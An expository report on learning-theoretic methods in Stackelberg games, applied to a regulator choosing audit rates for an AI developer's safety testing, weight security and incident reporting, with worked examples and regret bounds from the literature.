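*Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) gives an example in which the defender does best never to experiment. The defender has one guard for two targets and faces one of two types of attacker, each equally likely. If it guarded the first target 60% of the time and the second 40%, it would learn from a single attack which type it faced. But one type would respond by attacking the first target, where a successful attack does enormous damage. When that damage is large compared with the number of rounds, the defender should assume that it faces the dangerous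 type and guard the first target two thirds of the time.

A precise answer also leaves little room for the threshold to rise. If the developer's saving rose from $4 million to $4.1 million, its threshold would rise to 0.41, and it would start skipping its tests at the rate of 0.4063 that the regulator had worked to find. A regulator that had stayed at 0.5 would see no difference, because the developer would still run its tests at that rate.

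### Two obligations and one audit team

The developer now has a second obligation, to protect its model's weights from theft. Skipping this security work saves it $3 million. The detection rate and the penalty are the same as for the tests, so the threshold for security is 0.3. The regulator has one audit team, which in each round can audit the tests, the security or neither. An audit policy now consists of two numbers, the probability p₁ of auditing the tests and the probability p₂ of auditing the security. Their sum can't exceed 1, and the remainder is the probability of no audit.

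The developer also has three actions: comply with both obligations, skip the tests, or skip the security work. We assume skipping both would be obvious without an audit. The developer's average gain, in millions of dollars, is 0 if it complies, 4 − 10p₁ if it skips the tests, and 3 − 10p₂ if it skips the security work. It chooses the action with the largest average gain.

| Developer's best response | Policies that draw this response |
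|---|---|
| Complies with both | p₁ at least 0.4 and p₂ at least 0.3 |
| Skips the tests | p₁ below 0.4 and below p₂ + 0.1 |
| Skips the security work | p₂ below 0.3 and p₁ above p₂ + 0.1 |

The possible policies form a triangle whose corners are "always audit the tests", "always audit the security" and "never audit". The three sets in the table divide this triangle into three pieces, which game theorists call best-response regions. Their edges are straight because the developer's average gains change in proportion to the audit probabilities. The regions are convex, meaning that if two policies draw the same response, so does every policy on the line between them. When the regulator has more than three actions, the regions are polytopes, which are the higher-dimensional equivalent of polygons and have flat faces.

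The regulator knows none of the numbers in the table, but it can find the edges by bisection, starting from two policies that produce different responses. Suppose the developer skips the tests when the regulator never audits, (0, 0), and complies when the regulator splits the team's time evenly, (0.5, 0.5). The response must change somewhere on the line between these two policies, and bisection finds the change at (0.4, 0.4). A second search, between (0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), finds a change at (0.4, 0.5). Two points determine a straight line, so the regulator now knows the edge p₁ = 0.4. It finds the edge p₂ = 0.3 in the same way, with two more searches.

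The edge between the two violations is a little harder to find. The developer skips the tests at (0.2, 0.8) and the security work at (0.8, 0.2), but it complies halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). A search along the line between those two policies would therefore only find an edge the regulator already knows. The regulator can instead start from a policy where the known edges still allow either violation, such as (0.2, 0.2). The developer skips the tests there, and a search from that point to (0.8, 0.2) finds the missing edge at (0.3, 0.2). One more search finds a second point on the edge, which determines the whole line. If each of the six searches takes seven rounds, the regulator has used about 42 rounds.

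The regulator can now choose a policy. Within each region, its own average payoff is also a linear function of the audit probabilities, so the best policy in the region is at a corner. In the complying region, the regulator pays only for its audits, and the cheapest corner is (0.4, 0.3), which costs $0.7 million a round. In either of the other regions, the regulator would lose more than $48 million a round if skipped security work does as much harm as skipped tests.

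When there are too few auditors to deter both violations, the important boundary is the one where the developer switches from one violation to the other. Suppose the developer saves $6 million by skipping the tests and $7 million by skipping the security work. The thresholds are then 0.6 and 0.7, and a single team can't meet both. If skipping the security work is much more harmful, the regulator should audit security 55% of the time and the tests 45%. The two violations are then equally tempting, and a very slight shift towards security makes the developer skip the tests rather than the security work.

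### What the regulator never has to learn

As with a single obligation, the regulator learns from these searches how large the developer's savings are relative to its penalty, but not the size of either. It also can't learn about a cost that the developer bears whatever it does. If every audit took up $1 million of the developer's staff time whether or not it had complied, the developer would make the same choices as if audits took up none. The regulator therefore can't learn from those choices how much audits cost developers that follow the rules. A legislature might well want to know that, but the regulator doesn't need it to find the policy that is best by its own payoffs.

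The reason is how a leader computes its best commitment. As Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) explain in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, the leader finds the best policy that draws each possible response, then picks the best of these policies. It knows from its own payoffs what each response is worth to it. The follower's payoffs enter only as constraints that mark where the follower switches from one response to another, and those constraints are the boundaries of the regions.

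### How many responses it takes

The regulator has m actions and the developer has n. The precision of the payoffs, L, is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write them down. Knowing the precision lets the regulator end a search with an exact answer. After the seven rounds of bisection above, for example, the threshold was in a range 1/128 wide. Two different fractions with denominators of 11 or less are at least 1/110 apart, so that range contains only one of them, 2/5. A regulator that knew the threshold was such a fraction would know that it was exactly 0.4.

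Letchford and colleagues gave the first algorithm for learning the best commitment in a general game. It starts by trying random policies until it has found one in every region. For each response it keeps an overestimate of the region, which at first is the whole space of policies. Wherever two overestimates overlap, it tries a policy in the overlap and then bisects from there to a known policy with a different response, as in the search that began at (0.2, 0.2). This gives one point on a new boundary. The algorithm then draws a very small shape around the point and bisects between corners on opposite sides of the boundary, until it has enough points to fix it. When no overestimates overlap, it has all the boundaries. The number of responses it needs is

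O((n log n)/v + m n² L),

where v is the smallest region's share of the policy space, and O means that the number grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. The second term covers the bisection: at most about n² boundaries, m points on each, and a number of rounds proportional to L for each point. The first term covers the random search. If the developer gives some response to only one policy in a million, the algorithm needs about a million random tries to find it.

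Letchford and colleagues therefore ignore regions smaller than v, or assume there are none. They also assume that no two boundaries coincide, and that the follower has no reason to mislead the leader because it is either myopic or replaced each round.

Their algorithm has a further problem in security games, because m can be very large. Twenty audit teams that can each examine one of two obligations have over a million possible assignments. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) avoids this by working directly with the probability of covering each target, which takes only n numbers for n targets. Its algorithm starts from a policy inside a region and moves by random steps towards policies that are better for the defender. After each step it checks only whether the attacker still chooses the same target, so it never has to reconstruct the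 region's boundaries.

To find new regions without random guessing, the algorithm leaves uncovered every target that the attacker hasn't yet chosen. If the attacker goes for one of these, the defender has found a new region. If it never does, even as the others become better protected, the defender would gain nothing by covering them. With probability 1 − δ the algorithm gets within ε of the best possible payoff after

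O(n^6.5 (log(n/εδ) + L))

responses, provided that every region that isn't empty contains a ball of radius 1/2^L. This grows far more slowly than an exponential, but with ten targets n^6.5 is already more than three million. Blum and colleagues concede that learning from attacks is questionable when the attacker is a terrorist, and recommend it for routine work such as catching smugglers. A skipped safety test seems closer to smuggling in how often it might happen, though perhaps not in how much harm one case can do.

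Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, returned to general games and removed the random search. Their algorithm checks the corners of each overestimate. If every corner draws the same response, then by convexity so does everything between them, and the overestimate is the true region. If a corner draws a response the algorithm hasn't met before, it has found a new region. This takes

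O(m n² L + n × C(m+n, m))

responses, where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of m + n. The number is manageable when either side has only a few actions, but when both have many it grows exponentially.

Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. They constructed a game in which the leader would gain a great deal from one of the follower's responses. The follower gives that response, if at all, only when the leader divides its probability almost evenly over one particular half of its actions. The follower's other responses don't reveal which half, so the leader has to try every half to be sure of finding the response or ruling it out. With 20 actions, there are 184,756 halves.

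Audits are unlikely to create such a game, because auditing one obligation makes violating it less attractive and doesn't change the appeal of violating the others. Security games have the same structure, which lets Peng and colleagues check only one policy for each known target. That policy gives the target as much cover as possible while keeping it the attacker's first choice among the known targets, and gives the undiscovered targets none. If the attacker doesn't switch to an undiscovered target under this policy, it won't under any other policy that keeps the same known target its first choice among the known ones. This reduces the number of responses needed to O(n³L).

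Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of queries needed to roughly n, the number of targets, times logarithmic factors, which is close to the minimum. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* proves that if the defender wastes no cover on targets the attacker wouldn't choose, its best policy is also the one that leaves the attacker worst off. An attack on a target therefore shows that the best policy covers that target at least as heavily as the current one does. Their algorithm, CLINCH, repeatedly tries the centre of the range of policies that remain possible, and each response rules out a substantial part of that range. CLINCH then runs one bisection per target to remove wasted cover.

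Haghtalab and colleagues assume that each region has some minimum width and that extra cover always makes a target less attractive by at least some minimum amount. Compliance breaks the second condition because it earns the developer 0 at any audit rate, so their theorem doesn't directly apply to an audit game. But a regulator can bisect the audit rate for one obligation at a time. In the example with two obligations, it can hold the security rate at 0.5 while it bisects the testing rate between 0 and 0.5, then hold the testing rate at 0.5 while it bisects the security rate. Each search takes six rounds, so the two take 12 rounds instead of 42. This works only because the team has enough time to deter one violation while the regulator experiments with the audit rate for the other.

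For general games, *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) found that Peng and colleagues' result depended on strong assumptions. Every region had to be either empty or larger than a certain size, no boundaries could coincide, and no more than m boundaries could meet at a point. The follower also had to break ties in whatever way suited the algorithm, which is a demanding assumption to make about a developer. Even when all of these assumptions held, the algorithm could fail, because it sometimes bisected along a line that lay entirely within one region. It could also take exponentially long, because it picked starting points at random with unlimited precision. A starting point could therefore be extremely close to a boundary, and bisection would need many rounds to separate the two.

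Bacchiocchi and colleagues repair this by picking random points from a grid of limited precision and by testing policies just inside each corner instead of at the corner itself. They need none of the four assumptions, only the usual convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. With probability at least 1 − ζ, their algorithm finds an exactly optimal commitment after

Õ(n² (m⁷ L log(1/ζ) + C(m+n, m)))

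responses, where the tilde means that the formula also leaves out logarithmic factors. The exponential growth remains, as Peng and colleagues' lower bound says it must. With three actions on each side, n² × m⁷ is 19,683, although the worked example needed only about 42 rounds. The formula covers the worst possible game, so it is a poor forecast for any particular one.

### Developers that have to guess the audit rate

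All of these algorithms rely on the developer knowing the audit policy and responding to it at once. If the regulator doesn't announce its policy, the developer has to guess it. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, assume that the follower's guesses are calibrated, which means roughly that in the rounds where it predicts a 40% chance of an audit, audits occur at an average rate of 40%. They prove that the leader can still learn to get the same average payoff in the long run as if it knew the follower's payoffs and the follower could see its policy, but no more. However, a developer needs a long record of audits before its guesses become calibrated, and nothing obliges it to comply in the meantime.

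A follower might also ignore probabilities and favour whichever action has worked best so far. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that no efficient algorithm can reliably plan a near-optimal sequence of actions against such a follower, even if the leader knows the follower's payoffs and exact learning rule. The result holds unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A regulator that announces its audit rate avoids this planning problem if developers believe the announcement, because they then respond to that rate rather than to their memory of past audits.

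## Many cost types: when responses alone are not enough

Bisection works when every response comes from a developer with the same costs. But a regulator may face a different company each time, or one company whose newest model takes longer to test than the last. Game theorists model this by drawing the follower's type at random each round from a fixed set of K types. The leader doesn't know how often each type comes up, and must announce its policy before learning which type it faces.

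Suppose there are two types of developer, with the same detection rate and penalty as before. A low-cost developer saves $4 million by skipping its tests, so its threshold is 0.4. A high-cost developer saves $7 million, so its threshold is 0.7. At an audit rate of 0.7, both comply, and the regulator pays $0.7 million a round for audits. At 0.4, audits cost only $0.4 million a round, but the regulator loses $48.4 million in total whenever it meets a high-cost developer. If a fraction q of developers are high-cost, the average loss at 0.4 is 0.4 + 48q million dollars a round. The lower rate is better only if q is below 0.3/48, or one in 160.

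To choose between the two rates, the regulator has to find out how common high-cost developers are. Under type feedback, it can announce 0.7, at which everyone complies, and count the types as it learns them. Under action feedback, it learns nothing about q at 0.7 because both types comply. A rate of 0.5 separates the types, but every high-cost developer then skips its tests, at a cost of $48 million.

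The difficulty also depends on whether the regulator knows each possible type's payoffs in advance. The table gives the regret after T rounds in each case, with one developer per round and omitting logarithmic factors. As before, the regulator has m actions, the developer has n, and L is the number of bits in the developer's payoffs.

| | Type feedback | Action feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Possible payoffs known | At most about √(min(m, K) × T) (Personnat and colleagues) | At most about K√T (Personnat and colleagues) |
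| Possible payoffs unknown | At most about K²√T for a fixed m, plus a large term that grows very slowly with T (Bollini and colleagues) | Can reach the order of 2^(2L) (Bollini and colleagues) |

### When the regulator knows the possible costs

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) began this line of research. It studies a defender who knows every type of attacker that might come but not their order, which may be the worst possible. As with a single type, the defender only has to consider policies at the corners of best-response regions. In the example with two types, these are audit rates of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

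Under type feedback, the regulator can calculate after each round the payoff each of these candidates would have produced, including those it didn't announce. A standard learning algorithm then favours the candidates that have done best so far, and its regret grows like √T.

Under action feedback, the regulator first has to infer how common each type is from developers' responses. Suppose there are three types, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. No single audit rate can tell all three apart, but two rates can. If half of developers skip their tests at an audit rate of 0.3, then half have a threshold of 0.4 or 0.7. If a tenth skip at 0.5, then a tenth have a threshold of 0.7, which leaves 40% with a threshold of 0.4 and 50% with a threshold of 0.2. Balcan, Blum and colleagues prove that with K types, K well-chosen policies are always enough to calculate these shares.

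Their algorithm divides the T rounds into Z blocks and spends K rounds of each block on these probes. More blocks mean more probes, and the regret from probing grows in proportion to Z. Fewer blocks mean fewer chances to correct the policy, and the regret from this is proportional to T/√Z. Setting Z to about T^(2/3) balances the two, and total regret then grows like T^(2/3). Learning is considerably slower than with type feedback. Ignoring constants, the average regret falls to 1% of the largest possible loss after 10,000 rounds if regret grows like √T, and after a million rounds if it grows like T^(2/3).

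Personnat and colleagues have since closed this gap, assuming that types are drawn at random with fixed frequencies. Their method uses the known payoff of each policy against each type. For example, an audit rate of 0.4 gives the regulator a payoff of −0.4 against a low-cost developer and −48.4 against a high-cost one, while a rate of 0.7 gives −0.7 against both. Every policy's average payoff is a sum of such numbers weighted by the same K unknown frequencies. A response to one policy can therefore improve the estimates for all the others, so the regulator doesn't need to set rounds aside for probes.

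Their algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it chooses the policy whose average payoff could be highest, given the responses so far. In the example it would start at 0.4, because high-cost developers might be rarer than one in 160. It would move to 0.7 once developers had skipped too many tests for that to be plausible. The algorithm's regret is of order K√T log T.

With type feedback the algorithm is simpler, since the regulator can announce the policy that would have done best against the types it has met so far. The regret is at most of order √(KT) or √(mT log(KnT)), whichever is smaller. The second formula hardly grows with the number of types, because the regulator only needs an accurate estimate of what each policy earns, not of every type's frequency. Personnat and colleagues also prove that, with either kind of feedback, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(min(m,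 K) × T).

A regulator will often announce one audit rate to several developers, and these results extend to that case. Five developers with three possible types each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of types. If the developers' types are independent, the regulator can estimate the type frequencies for each developer separately, and under type feedback the regret grows like √(15T) instead of √(243T). Under action feedback, the optimistic algorithm's regret has a factor of 243 in front of √T. A second algorithm treats each region of policies as a single option and reduces the factor to about 85, if the regulator only decides whether to audit and the developers only decide whether to comply.

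All of this assumes that one developer's choice doesn't affect another's payoffs. That is doubtful for companies racing to release similar models, because a delay hurts a company more when its competitors have skipped their tests.

### Unknown costs and action feedback

Bollini and colleagues drop the assumption that the leader knows the possible payoffs. Their main negative result is that responses alone are almost useless in one family of games. In these games, the leader has three actions, the follower has four, and there are three equally likely types.

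The construction can be described as an audit problem. The developer has to test its model, protect the model's weights and report incidents, and it can either comply with all three obligations or break one. One audit team examines one obligation in each round, so a policy consists of the probabilities of auditing each obligation, which add up to 1. Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always audit the tests", "always audit the security" and "always audit the reporting". The regulator earns 1 if the developer complies and 0 if it doesn't.

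Type A saves $4 million by skipping the tests, $3 million by skipping the security work and $2 million by failing to report. Its thresholds are therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 0.9, so the team can deter all three violations with 0.1 to spare. The policies that do so form a small triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Its sides are a tenth as long as those of the large triangle, so it covers a hundredth of the area.

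Types B and C comply under exactly the same policies as type A. Under any other policy, the three types break three different rules:

| Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the tests | Fails to report | Skips the security work |
| Skips the security work | Skips the tests | Fails to report |
| Fails to report | Skips the security work | Skips the tests |

If every developer were of type A, the regulator could learn from each violation how to change its policy. At (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), for instance, type A skips the tests, so the regulator would know to audit the tests more. But with three equally likely types, each of the three violations has a probability of one third at that policy. These probabilities are the same at every policy outside the small triangle, wherever the triangle is. After a skipped test, the regulator therefore knows that the policy it tried was outside the small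 triangle, but not in which direction to move.

So the regulator can only search. The large triangle contains 100 places where a small triangle of this size could be. The regulator does best to try points where several of these places share a corner, because one failure then rules out all of them. At most six places can share a corner, so checking all 100 takes at least 17 rounds.

The same count works for a smaller target. If the sides of the small triangle are 1/2^B as long as those of the large one, there are 2^B × 2^B = 4^B possible places, and T rounds can check at most 6T of them. Suppose chance picks the place, and let T be 4^B/24. The regulator can then check at most a quarter of the places, so with a probability of at least 3/4 it never finds the right one and earns nothing in any round. The best fixed policy would have earned 1 in every round. The expected regret is therefore at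 least

3/4 × 4^B/24 = 4^B/32.

Choosing the probes at random doesn't help, by an argument called Yao's minimax principle. A random method picks a fixed method at random, and every fixed method does this badly on average over the possible places. Any method must therefore do this badly for at least one place.

A smaller triangle needs more precise payoffs to define its edges, so the number of bits in the payoffs, L, grows in proportion to B. Bollini and colleagues state the result as a regret of order 2^(2L) over a similar number of rounds. Their proof sets B to L divided by a constant, so the exponent is strictly 2L divided by that constant, but the growth is still exponential. They note that for L = 32, a common size for numbers in a computer, 2^(2L) is 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. The constant could make the true figure far smaller.

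Measuring the difficulty in audit rates may be more informative. If the small triangle has sides of 0.01, there are 10,000 places to check, and after about 417 rounds the regulator has at least a 3/4 chance of never having seen a developer comply. With sides of 0.001, that chance is still at least 3/4 after about 41,700 rounds.

Bollini and colleagues summarise this by saying that no-regret learning is unattainable under action feedback, which is slightly stronger than what the theorem shows. In any one of these games, a regulator that tried every place in turn would eventually find the small triangle, and its regret would stop growing. The theorem shows that finding it can take exponentially long, so it rules out learning in a practical amount of time.

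The construction also depends on two unusual features. First, the audit team has almost no time to spare, whereas a team with more time would have a larger triangle to aim for. Second, types B and C have strange preferences. When the regulator audits the tests too little, type B fails to report incidents, however closely the regulator watches the reporting. Ordinary compliance costs may rule out such behaviour, in which case the lower bound need not apply.

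### Unknown costs and type feedback

Suppose the regulator in the same game also learned after each round whether it had faced type A, B or C. It could then keep a separate record for each type, and every skipped test in type A's record would be a reason to audit the tests more. The bisection methods for a single developer would therefore work again. They would need dozens of responses from type A, which appears in a third of rounds on average, instead of a search through thousands of places.

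Bollini and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for any number of types. It runs in stages, with a precision ε that starts at 1/K and halves at each new stage. Each stage has three steps.

The regulator first keeps one policy in force for a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² and counts how often each type appears. With three types and a 1% chance of error in each stage, the counting takes 29 rounds in the first stage, 116 in the second and 461 in the third. The regulator then sets aside any type that makes up less than 2ε of the count, because learning how a rare type responds would take too long and the loss from ignoring it is small compared with the largest possible loss.

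Next, the regulator learns the best-response regions of each type that is common enough, unless it already knows them from an earlier stage. It uses Bacchiocchi and colleagues' algorithm for a single type, which repeatedly requires that type's response to one policy. The regulator therefore keeps each policy in force until the type appears, which takes at most about 1/ε rounds. Balcan, Blum and colleagues point out that Letchford and colleagues suggested the same approach in 2009.

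In the last step, the regulator estimates the average payoff of each remaining policy from its estimate of how common each type is and its knowledge of how the common types respond. It then discards the policies that are clearly worse than the best. If the regulator's payoffs range from 0 to 1, every policy it keeps is within 14Kε of the optimum. In the next stage, it experiments only with these policies.

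Once the counting takes up most of the time, each stage has about four times as many rounds as the one before but loses half as much per round, so its regret is twice as large. A total that doubles whenever the number of rounds quadruples grows like √T. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of the order of

K² log(K/δ) √T + β log²(T),

apart from some smaller logarithmic factors. The number β doesn't depend on T and comes mostly from learning the regions. It contains the factor K^(m+2) × n^(2m+2), which is already about 16 million for three types, three regulator actions and four developer actions. The factor grows exponentially with m, which is why the √T result holds only for a fixed number of regulator actions. Peng and colleagues' lower bound makes some such growth unavoidable.

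Personnat and colleagues' lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on √T regret, even if the regulator already knows all the payoffs. So under type feedback, not knowing developers' costs greatly increases regret in the early rounds but doesn't change how it grows in the long run.

### Does a company's name reveal its type?

A regulator of AI developers has an advantage over the defenders in these models because it knows which company it is dealing with. None of these papers discusses whether a company's name could serve as a type label, so this argument is an inference from their assumptions rather than a published result.

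If each company's costs were stable, its name would be a perfect label for its cost type. The name would be better than type feedback, because the regulator knows it before announcing an audit rate and can set a different rate for each company. In the example with two types, the regulator could audit the low-cost company at 0.4 and the high-cost company at 0.7, whereas a common rate would have to be 0.7. The problem would split into one single-type problem per company, and the methods of the previous section would solve each of them. However, each company would need its own search, with its own violations. Stepping the rate down cautiously from 0.5 cost about $49 million for one developer, so it would cost about $245 million for five similar ones.

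Each company would then be a type drawn at random once, which the regulator faces repeatedly. Blum and colleagues describe how to plan for this case with Monte Carlo tree search if the regulator starts with a rough idea of which costs are likely. The method simulates many possible sequences of policies and responses and concentrates on the most promising ones, so the regulator can weigh what it would learn from a probe against the harm if the company responds with a violation. If the law required the same audit rate for every company, the regulator would still get type feedback from the companies' names and could use Bollini and colleagues' algorithm with one type per company.

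A developer's compliance costs may well change from one model to the next. A two-week delay, for example, costs far more for a major release than for a modest one. There seem to be no public figures on how much any developer's costs vary between models.

Suppose a company's threshold is 0.4 for routine updates and 0.7 for major releases. A regulator that thinks the company has a single threshold announces 0.5, and the company complies because it is releasing an update. The regulator concludes that the threshold is at most 0.5, then searches only below that rate and settles near 0.4. At the next major release, the company skips its tests and the regulator loses about $48 million. The regulator now knows that the company has more than one type, but not how many or how common each is. Even with only this company to audit, it again faces unknown costs with action feedback.

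At the extreme, every model has its own costs and no type ever comes up twice. Bollini and colleagues' algorithm can't learn in this case, because it needs many responses from the same type. Its regret bound is also uninformative, because with as many types as rounds, K²√T is larger than T, and regret can't exceed T when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues prove that with unlimited types, learning can fail even under type feedback. In their example, a defender divides one guard's time between two valuable targets, and a third is worthless. Each attacker attacks the worthless target only if the guard's share of time at the first target lies within a certain range. The first attacker's range is either the lower or the upper half of all possible shares, and each later attacker's range is one half of the previous attacker's.

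The defender learns each attacker's type after the attack but can only guess which half comes next, so it guesses wrong half the time. Some share of time lies within all the ranges, and using it every round would have prevented all the damage. The regret after T rounds is therefore at least T/2.

Developers' costs are unlikely to change in such an awkward order. If they vary at random around a stable pattern, the regulator could still do well as long as it learned the actual cost after each round, not just a label. It could then work out the developer's threshold and what every other audit rate would have achieved. This is the case of known payoffs with type feedback, in which regret hardly grows with the number of types. However, developers might not reveal their costs truthfully.

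The regulator can also base the audit rate on what it knows about each model, such as its size, whether it is an update, and whether a competitor has just released something similar. Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, began the study of games in which both players see such information before the leader commits. They showed that no-regret learning is impossible if both the information and the types can arrive in the worst possible order. When one of the two is random, their algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3) under action feedback. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, improved this to about √T. Both papers assume the leader knows the possible payoffs.

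*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) comes closest to the case of a regulator that knows a company's name. It assumes that this kind of information predicts the company's type. The leader doesn't know the rule that links the information to the type, but it has a set of candidate rules that includes the right one. It also knows the possible payoffs and learns the type after each round. The leader can then learn even if the information arrives in the worst order, as long as the set of candidate rules isn't too complex. What counts as too complex depends on the game, because a wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a worse policy. For example, a regulator that mistakes one type for another loses nothing if the same audit rate is best for both.

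A regulator that doesn't know the possible costs could treat each combination of company and kind of model as a separate type. With five companies and four kinds of model, it would have 20 thresholds to find. Costs are more likely to be stable within narrower categories, but each category then has fewer releases from which to learn its threshold.

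## When more auditing always brings more compliance

The impossibility result of Bollini and colleagues covers every possible table of payoffs, but ordinary compliance costs produce a much narrower range of tables. With one obligation, a developer that complies at one audit rate also complies at every higher rate. This property, called monotonicity, is enough to let a regulator learn from developers' responses, even if it knows nothing about their costs.

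### Compliance has nowhere to hide

With one obligation, a policy is a single audit rate between 0 and 1. A developer that complies at 0.41 also complies at 0.42 and at 0.9, so it complies at every rate from its threshold up to 1. Compliance therefore cannot be confined to a short range, say from 0.40 to 0.41, with violations on both sides. Such a range would be the equivalent of the small triangle of policies in the impossible game, where the developer complied only inside the triangle and violations elsewhere did not help locate it.

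If any audit rate deters a developer, a rate of 1 does, so the regulator always knows which rate to set to get compliance. It also learns from every violation that the developer's threshold is above the announced rate.

The same holds for a mixture of types. Suppose 50% of developers have a threshold of 0.2, 40% have a threshold of 0.4 and 10% have a threshold of 0.7. The share that complies is zero below 0.2, then rises to 50% at 0.2, 90% at 0.4 and 100% at 0.7. The size and position of these steps depend on the mixture, but every step is an increase.

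This also removes the difficulty in Balcan, Blum and colleagues' example with unlimited types, where the defender could have prevented all the damage with one fixed policy but could not tell which one. A regulator with one obligation knows that an audit rate of 1 deters every developer that can be deterred, whatever order they arrive in. It only has to learn whether a lower rate would do nearly as well for less money.

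### A grid of audit rates

A simple learning method follows from this. The derivation below for the audit game is original to this report, though a recent paper proves nearly the same result for a related model.

The regulator can limit itself to N evenly spaced audit rates, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. If the best rate lies between two of these, the regulator can round it up to the next one. Every developer that complied at the best rate still complies at the higher one. The audit rate rises by at most 1/N, so if an audit costs k, the extra auditing costs at most k/N a round. Other developers may also start to comply, which only helps the regulator as long as the harm from a violation exceeds the value of catching it. Rounding down would be much riskier, because a rate slightly below a threshold that many developers share could lose the compliance of all of them.

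The regulator now has to find the best of N rates by trying them. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and learns about each one only by playing it. A standard algorithm called Exp3 gives every rate a weight, picks a rate at random in proportion to the weights, and raises the weights of rates that do well. The regulator would announce the chosen rate before the developer acts. If payoffs are scaled so that the worst round loses 1, the regret against the best of the N rates is about √(NT), apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. The total regret is then about

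kT/N + √(NT).

A finer grid makes the first term smaller and the second larger. With N around T^(1/3), both are of order T^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Neither developers' costs nor the number of types appears in the formula. The rounding argument applies to each round separately, so the types don't have to be drawn at random. But the regulator has to observe in every round whether the developer complied, and it probably can't do so for violations that only an audit can reveal.

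The dollar figures are much less encouraging. In the running example, an audit costs $1 million and the worst round loses about $50 million, so k is 1/50 after scaling. Over a million rounds, the best grid has about 12 rates, and the formula gives a regret of about $0.26 million a round. Over 20,000 rounds, the best grid has three rates, and the regret is about $0.95 million a round. The regulator could do almost as well by auditing every release for $1 million a round, without learning anything. No developer is likely to release 20,000 frontier models, so the guarantee has little practical value here, even though it shows that the general impossibility result doesn't apply.

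The published version is *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), which studies a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants and announces how often it will check each kind of claim. An applicant fakes a claim if faking it saves more than the expected penalty, which gives the same kind of threshold as in the audit game. The paper's method, like the derivation above, rounds audit rates up to a grid and runs Exp3. With one kind of claim to check, the paper proves a regret of order T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, for any number and mixture of unknown types.

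They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower regret growth. In their hard case, about T^(1/3) equally common types have evenly spaced thresholds, and an audit costs exactly as much as deterring a violation is worth. Raising the audit rate by one step therefore adds as much in audit costs as it gains in deterrence, so every step is equally good. If a few applicants' thresholds fall by one step, one audit rate becomes slightly better than the rest. Only responses at that rate change, so the auditor has to try every rate many times to find it.

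This balance would be unusual in the AI example, where a violation does about 50 times as much harm as an audit costs. Roughly 98% of developers would have to comply even when hardly audited, while the other 2% had thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. If many developers share a threshold, the loss from auditing below it is so large that it would soon be noticed.

Learning is faster when thresholds are spread smoothly and high ones are rarer than low ones. Each increase in the audit rate then deters fewer additional violators than the one before, so the auditor's payoff has a single peak, and the auditor can compare nearby rates to tell whether to audit more or less. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that regret in this case grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. These conditions may hold for lenders with thousands of applicants, but with only a handful of frontier developers, compliance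 is more likely to rise in a few large steps.

### Learning a price from sales

A shop that doesn't know what its customers will pay has almost the same problem. It posts a price and sees only whether the next customer buys. A customer who buys at $10 would also have bought at $8, just as a developer that complies at 0.4 would also have complied at 0.5. In *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, Kleinberg and Leighton (2003) analysed this problem for a seller with an unlimited supply of a good such as a song, and measured the seller's regret against the best single price.

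| What customers are willing to pay | Regret after T customers |
|---|---|
| The same amount for everyone | log log T |
| Amounts drawn at random from a fixed distribution | √T |
| Amounts that arrive in the worst possible order | T^(2/3) |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the second row: after 10,000 customers, the shop has lost about 100 customers' worth of revenue to learning. Under the third row, it would have lost about 460. The √T result requires a well-behaved demand curve, as *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) notes when it extends the result to contracts. Without that condition, learning from random types can be as slow as the third row, as the evenly spaced thresholds in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's hard case show.

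The first row is far better than bisection would achieve, because a price slightly too high loses the whole sale, while one slightly too low loses only a little money. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) explains how Kleinberg and Leighton's method exploits this difference. The shop raises its price in small steps until a customer refuses, then returns to the last price a customer accepted and continues with steps the square of the previous size, so the steps shrink from 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256.

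A regulator would run the method in reverse, starting above the threshold and lowering the audit rate. For example, suppose the regulator has already seen the developer with a threshold of 0.4 comply at 0.5. A step of 1/4 lowers the rate to 0.25, and the developer skips its tests. The regulator returns to 0.5 and tries steps of 1/16. The developer complies at 0.4375 but skips its tests at 0.375. The regulator then returns to 0.4375 and lowers the rate in steps of 1/256 until the developer skips its tests at 0.3984. After 13 rounds and three violations, the regulator knows the threshold to within 1/256. Bisection from the same starting point takes only seven rounds but causes four violations. Reaching the next level of precision, 1/65,536, would cause one more violation with this method and about four more on average with bisection.

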